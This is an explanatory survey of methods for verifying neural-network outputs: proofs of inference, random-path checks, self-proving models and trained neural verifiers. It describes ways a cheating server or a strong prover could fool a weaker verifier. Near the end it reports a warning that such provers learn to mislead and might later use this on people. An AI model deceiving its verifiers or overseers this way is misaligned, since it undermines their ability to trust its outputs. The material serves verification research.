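In the preprint *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) check a claimed output y against C(x), the exact result without rounding, even though both parties calculate with limited precision. The verifier must accept if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀ and reject if |y − C(x)| > Δ, where Δ₀ < Δ.

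Running the exact protocol with rounded numbers would be unsound. The verifier would have to allow a small error in every check, and a cheating prover could shrink its error round by round until it fits within that allowance. Suppose a claim is off by 0.1, and the parties label the two terms of the sum 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. The prover can send a polynomial that is off by 0.05·(1 + X), since the errors at the two labels, 0.1 and 0, add up to 0.1. If the verifier then picks a random complex number X of absolute value 1, the error falls below 0.01 about 6% of the time. In exact arithmetic modulo a prime near 2^61, the error in such a polynomial becomes zero in one round with probability about 2^(−61).

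Das and colleagues build on an approximate sum-check protocol that Bitan and colleagues published earlier in 2026. They choose all labels and random numbers from the complex numbers of absolute value 1, which lets them bound how fast an error shrinks. They also set the allowed errors by working backward from the input layer, so that a large error in the output probably stays above the allowance at every step.

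The protocol needs extra numerical precision, and the upper bound on the number of extra digits grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For 100 layers, a trillion additions and multiplications and an error probability of 1/3, the bound is about 54,000 binary digits, ignoring constants, while networks often use 16-bit numbers. This precision is sufficient but may not be necessary. The protocol also covers only additions and multiplications, so a developer would first have to approximate ReLU by a polynomial. A zero-knowledge version can hide the weights, but its communication grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

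### Checking a few random paths

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the work by checking only a small part of the computation. Their protocol, which a conference on secure machine learning has accepted, works like this:

1. The prover runs the network and commits to the values of all its neurons with a hash tree.
2. The verifier picks a random output neuron. The prover reveals its value and the values of all neurons that feed into it.
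3. The verifier recomputes the neuron's value using the committed model's weights and rejects if it doesn't match.
4. The verifier picks one of the neurons that feed into it at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated random neurons worked poorly because the values usually differed from the correct ones only in the late layers. A path always passes through the late layers and ends at the input, which the prover can't change.

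Such a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes to produce, but its guarantee is weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call this guarantee other-model soundness, meaning that the verifier can detect a server that uses a model with substantially different behaviour. Their evidence is experimental. In tests with an image classifier (ResNet-18) and a 7-billion-parameter language model (Llama-2-7B), the check never missed a very different model.

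A prover could also cheat by running the right network but replacing the value of a single late neuron with a very large number and continuing the computation from there. Every check except the one on that neuron would succeed. In a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path passes through that neuron with probability 1/4,096, so the verifier would need to check about 12,300 paths to detect the change with 95% probability. Anchuri and colleagues tried several other attacks, including swapping output values, and detected all of them, but this doesn't rule out better ones.

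They recommend the method for settings where many queries together make detection likely or where a prover that gets caught faces a penalty, and both may apply to the bank. The revealed values also leak information about the model, so a company that wants to keep its weights secret would need additional protection. Anchuri and colleagues give a different protocol for two servers, at least one of them honest, that locates a disputed step in a number of rounds logarithmic in the model's size.

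### Correct outputs on a chosen test set

A proof of inference doesn't show that the output is right. Ghodsi and colleagues note that SafetyNets can't catch errors that come from the model itself. Even many such proofs don't establish an error rate unless the inputs are a random sample.

Suppose a company has 100,000 labelled scans and a classifier that errs on 8% of scans, so it classifies about 92,000 of them correctly. The company can publish valid proofs of inference for 49,000 scans the classifier got right and 1,000 it got wrong, which together show an error rate of 2%. Every output comes from the committed network and every label may be correct, but the reported error rate is a quarter of the true one because the company chose the scans after seeing the results.

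The company therefore must commit to the model before the auditor or a public lottery picks the inputs. The proofs of inference then guarantee that the answers come from that model, and the auditor can estimate or verify the error rate as before.

### Models that prove their answers

Even when a model's error rate is correct, a user learns little from it about any one answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, describe a student who gets the answer 42 from a language model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. The student wants to know whether 42 is right. A proof of inference wouldn't help, since it would only confirm that the model output 42.

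Amit and colleagues propose self-proving models, which give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is correct. (The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.) The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for a particular task. It must be complete and sound in the usual sense for every question, and s is the highest probability with which any prover can convince it of a wrong answer.

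The verifiability of a model is the probability that the verifier, after interacting with the model, accepts its answer to a random question. A model with verifiability β answers at least a fraction β − s of questions correctly. Verifiability is an average over questions, so the model may fail to prove some of its answers. But soundness holds for every question and every model, so a user who sees the verifier accept has good reason to trust that particular answer. The user doesn't need to know which model produced it, so no commitment to the weights is necessary.

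The model has to learn to prove its answers as well as find them. Amit and colleagues give two training methods:

- In Transcript Learning, an honest prover first produces correct answers with proofs that the verifier accepts. The model then learns to reproduce these transcripts token by token.
- In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs. The trainer runs the verifier on them and makes the accepted ones more likely.

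Transcript Learning needs accepted proofs to train on. When proofs are hard to find, the trainer can sometimes start from a proof and construct a question that it answers, but the model may then learn patterns specific to this construction instead of a general method. Reinforcement learning doesn't need existing proofs, but the model must already succeed sometimes. A model that proves one answer in a million produces one useful example per million attempts. Trainers can therefore begin with Transcript Learning and then switch to reinforcement learning. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning succeeds under certain conditions, including a form of convexity that deep networks generally lack.

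### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. A proof consists of two integers u and v such that

u·x₁ + v·x₂ = y,

where y is the claimed divisor of x₁ and x₂. For example, 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, and 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. A verifier can check this equation and that 18 divides both numbers. For the wrong answer 9, no proof exists, because any sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The verifier in this experiment never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0.

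The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which Amit and colleagues tested on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

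The intermediate steps come from the Euclidean algorithm, which computes u and v. Including them helped most. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training transcripts showed. Reinforcement learning took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for Transcript Learning.

The table also shows that a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, but only 1.2% of all answers were wrong. So about 97% of the rejected answers were correct, but the model had failed to prove them.

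The Euclidean algorithm finds the greatest common divisor and the proof almost instantly, so this task doesn't need a network, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs. Each task still requires its own trained model, and someone has to write a sound verifier for it. In principle, verifiers exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. But nobody can define what counts as a tumour on a scan in a way that a program could check.

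Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. Paradise, a co-author of the paper, qualifies this claim with "sort of" in the lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (2026). Such training often rewards a model for matching a stored answer, which doesn't give a later user proof that a new answer is correct.

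### Training the verifier as well

A neural network might learn to act as the verifier when nobody can write one by hand. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train a weak verifier together with stronger provers and compare several protocols. In one, the verifier exchanges several messages with a single prover. In others, the prover sends only one message, two provers debate, or the verifier questions two provers that can't communicate with each other.

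In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs with about ten nodes were identical up to renaming. Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier's network so that it couldn't reach high accuracy alone. With one prover and several messages, it learned to classify almost all pairs correctly. One simple strategy that works is to pick a node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. The other protocols didn't improve accuracy. A verifier that only receives a message can't use this strategy, and it seems harder to learn with two provers.

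The other experiment used human-written Python solutions to coding problems. For each problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o mini acted as the verifier and had to decide whether a program was correct. After eight rounds of training, all protocols did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The two protocols in which the verifier questions either one prover or two separate provers raised accuracy the most, by about 11%.

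Part of this gain may come from poor training of the lone verifier. It learned only from cases it had classified correctly, which made it reject more and more programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its predictions with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose sharply, while that of the interactive protocols changed little.

They also ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols reduced this number considerably, and the protocol with two separate provers reduced it most. But soundness requires that no prover can persuade the verifier to accept a wrong program, and these runs tested only the provers that had trained with the verifier. A different prover could search for messages that this verifier handles badly. Ruling out all such messages would require verifying a claim about every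 input of a neural network, which is itself hard.

In theory, training could lead to a sound verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day treat the protocol as a game and prove that a verifier is sound and complete exactly when it plays an approximate equilibrium in which it chooses its strategy first and its score depends on its worst input. The order matters. Paradise's slides show that in single-message proofs, players who choose at the same time can get stuck with a prover that sends nonsense and a verifier that rejects everything, since neither gains by changing its behaviour alone.

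In practice, training measures the average result on a limited set of examples and may never reach the right equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day caution against treating their method, in its current form, as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that it trains powerful provers to mislead a weaker verifier, and that such models might later use this skill on people.
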